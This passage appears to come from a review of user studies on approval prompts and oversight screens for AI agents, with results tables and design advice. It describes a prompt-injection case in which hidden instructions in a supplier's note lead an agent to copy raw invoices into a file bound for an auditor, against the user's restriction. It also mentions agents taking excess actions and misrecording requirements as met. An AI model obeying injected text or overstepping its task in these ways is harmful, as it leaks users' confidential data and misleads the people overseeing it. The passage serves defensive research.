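| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the new display, people made 37 correct judgments out of 48, up from 35 with the old one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgments came from accepting more right answers rather than catching more errors. They seem to have found errors faster with the new display, although with 12 people the difference could be due to chance. They were also more confident when they missed errors, but this difference was only just statistically significant.

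The green ticks beside the requirements may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. A person in a hurry could easily mistake that tick for an independent check. Participants valued the list of assumptions, which showed where the agent had chosen one option among several. But one participant pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete, and no list of an agent's actions can prove that.

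### Showing what a series of actions adds up to

An action that is harmless by itself can still complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions (a *prompt injection* attack) and copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. Later it asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request gives the user no reason to refuse.

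The proposed remedy is an approval screen that shows the combined effect: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and this action would send it to the auditor. The user's original restriction appears above in their own words, and each claim links to the recorded events behind it. The screen leaves the reviewer to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

Eighty unpaid volunteers tested this screen against three others, with 20 people on each. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in total.

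| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

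Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising the same facts around their effect further reduced unsafe approvals from 39 to 29, but after adjustment the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. Organising the facts this way also didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these whether they saw the log or the combined statement. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

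The fuller screens also made people refuse more legitimate requests, so part of the change is greater caution. But reviewers did get better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. The pooled figures give a *d′*, the measure of this ability, of about 1.3 for the short description, 1.6 for the log and 1.8 for the combined effect.

How much this helps depends on how rare unsafe requests are. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and people refuse at the same rates as in the experiment. With the short description, they would stop 4 or 5 of the 10 and refuse about 83 legitimate requests. With the combined effect, they would stop 7 or 8 and refuse about 140 legitimate requests. The extra refusals are probably justified for transfers of confidential data, since the user can allow a refused action later but can't recall the data. They probably aren't justified for moving files between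 folders. People who see so few unsafe requests would also be likely to stop reading, which the experiment didn't test.

People's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better here than with the log, whereas Microsoft's new display made people surer of their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues' design takes its facts from a recorder outside the agent and leaves the verdict to the person, while Microsoft's passed on the agent's account with a tick beside it. This difference might explain the results, but every combined statement in Hossain's experiment was correct. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could cause the over-reliance they want to prevent, and that this still needs testing.

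They also tested the recorder without any people, as a gate that blocks an action if it appears to break the user's restriction or if the evidence is incomplete. In 120 simulated attacks on one agent, the gate reduced the number that succeeded from 52 to 6, while the agent's completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. When the records had gaps, the gate got in the way much more, and the agent completed only 77% of its legitimate tasks.

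### Where to ask and what to show

These experiments are small, and each tested its own agent and tasks, so they support only modest advice. It seems safe to stop asking users to approve actions that are harmless and easy to undo. Yan's filter cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, and the share of excess actions blocked fell by only about 6 points, which could be chance in groups of that size. Users of Magentic-UI also wanted fewer prompts of this kind. They objected to being asked to approve a shopping basket, but didn't object to being asked to approve a payment.

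There is less reason to think prompts protect users much where they remain. Participants in the best of Yan's three groups still approved 4 in 10 excess actions, and people who saw the fullest screen in Hossain's experiment approved about a quarter of unsafe ones. If an agent should hardly ever do something, such as opening private messages for an unrelated task, it would be safer to block that action by default and let the user deliberately lift the block. An interface that offers "ask me first" between "always" and "never" should also explain that this option only postpones the decision. Yan proposes showing users, before they choose, examples of the requests they would later have to decide on.

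When the agent asks for approval, the evidence favours showing the user's own restriction, the exact action and the earlier steps relevant to it, drawn from records that the agent can't write to. Assumptions and missing information should be as prominent as completed steps. A tick should mean that something other than the agent has checked the item. The prompt could also let users correct the action, since several people wanted to do that, and when the only choices are yes and no, approving is the quickest way to keep the work moving.

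Close supervision has drawbacks, so designers can't simply add more of it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people completed 16 tasks on websites designed to manipulate them, eight alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and increased their mental load. The researchers chose Operator because it avoided such tricks better than the other agents, so some of the benefit may have come from the agent itself rather than from people's oversight.

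### What to make reversible

The timing of an approval request matters as much as its wording. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks after it has already done something irreversible, the user is only being notified and has no control. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as drafting messages instead of sending them, doing trial runs, and moving files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. Users seem to want these protections. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners cared about whether they had permitted an action, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

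None of the experiments here measured how much harm an undo button prevents, but it clearly can't help with everything. Among Yan's seven excess actions, the deleted timesheet would be recoverable from a recycle bin, and the insurance and lounge pass might be refundable. The user could take down the public post, but a burglar might already have read it. The assistant's reading of the bank transactions and private messages can't be undone, so protection has to come before the assistant reads them.

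Users also have to notice a mistake before they can undo it. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were usually confident when they missed a silent defect, so an undo button would not have helped them at the time. A long period for reversing an action is therefore more useful than a ten-second countdown, at least for mistakes that only show up later.

### Testing protection apart from satisfaction

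Of Yan's three designs, the rules stopped the fewest excess actions, but a company that tested the designs by asking users how much control they felt might still have picked them. Users felt similarly in control under all three designs, and the rules needed fewer prompts than approving everything and sound the most respectful of users' wishes.

The remedy is to measure which actions people stop. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends recording whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how demanding it is and whether they recover from the damage. A tester could plant actions that exceed the task, as Yan did, and count how many of them the user blocks and how many legitimate actions the user refuses. Questions about control, trust and satisfaction are still worth asking, since people abandon tools they dislike, but testers should report the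 answers separately.

Testers should also find out why an intervention failed. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) divides effective oversight into knowing what the system can do, seeing what it is doing, being able to change it, and acting in time. A user who approves a bad transfer because the prompt hid a file's contents needs a different remedy from one who saw everything and clicked "yes" out of habit. Data & Society warns that if the company fixes neither problem and still relies on the user's approval, the user becomes a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they had no real means of preventing.

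Good tests need many participants because planted unsafe actions must be fairly rare, or people will be more watchful than they are at home. Hossain and colleagues had 20 people use each screen and made half the requests unsafe, but could only estimate the benefit of their design to within a range of about 23 points. Halving that range would take roughly four times as many people, and even more if only a few requests in a hundred were unsafe.
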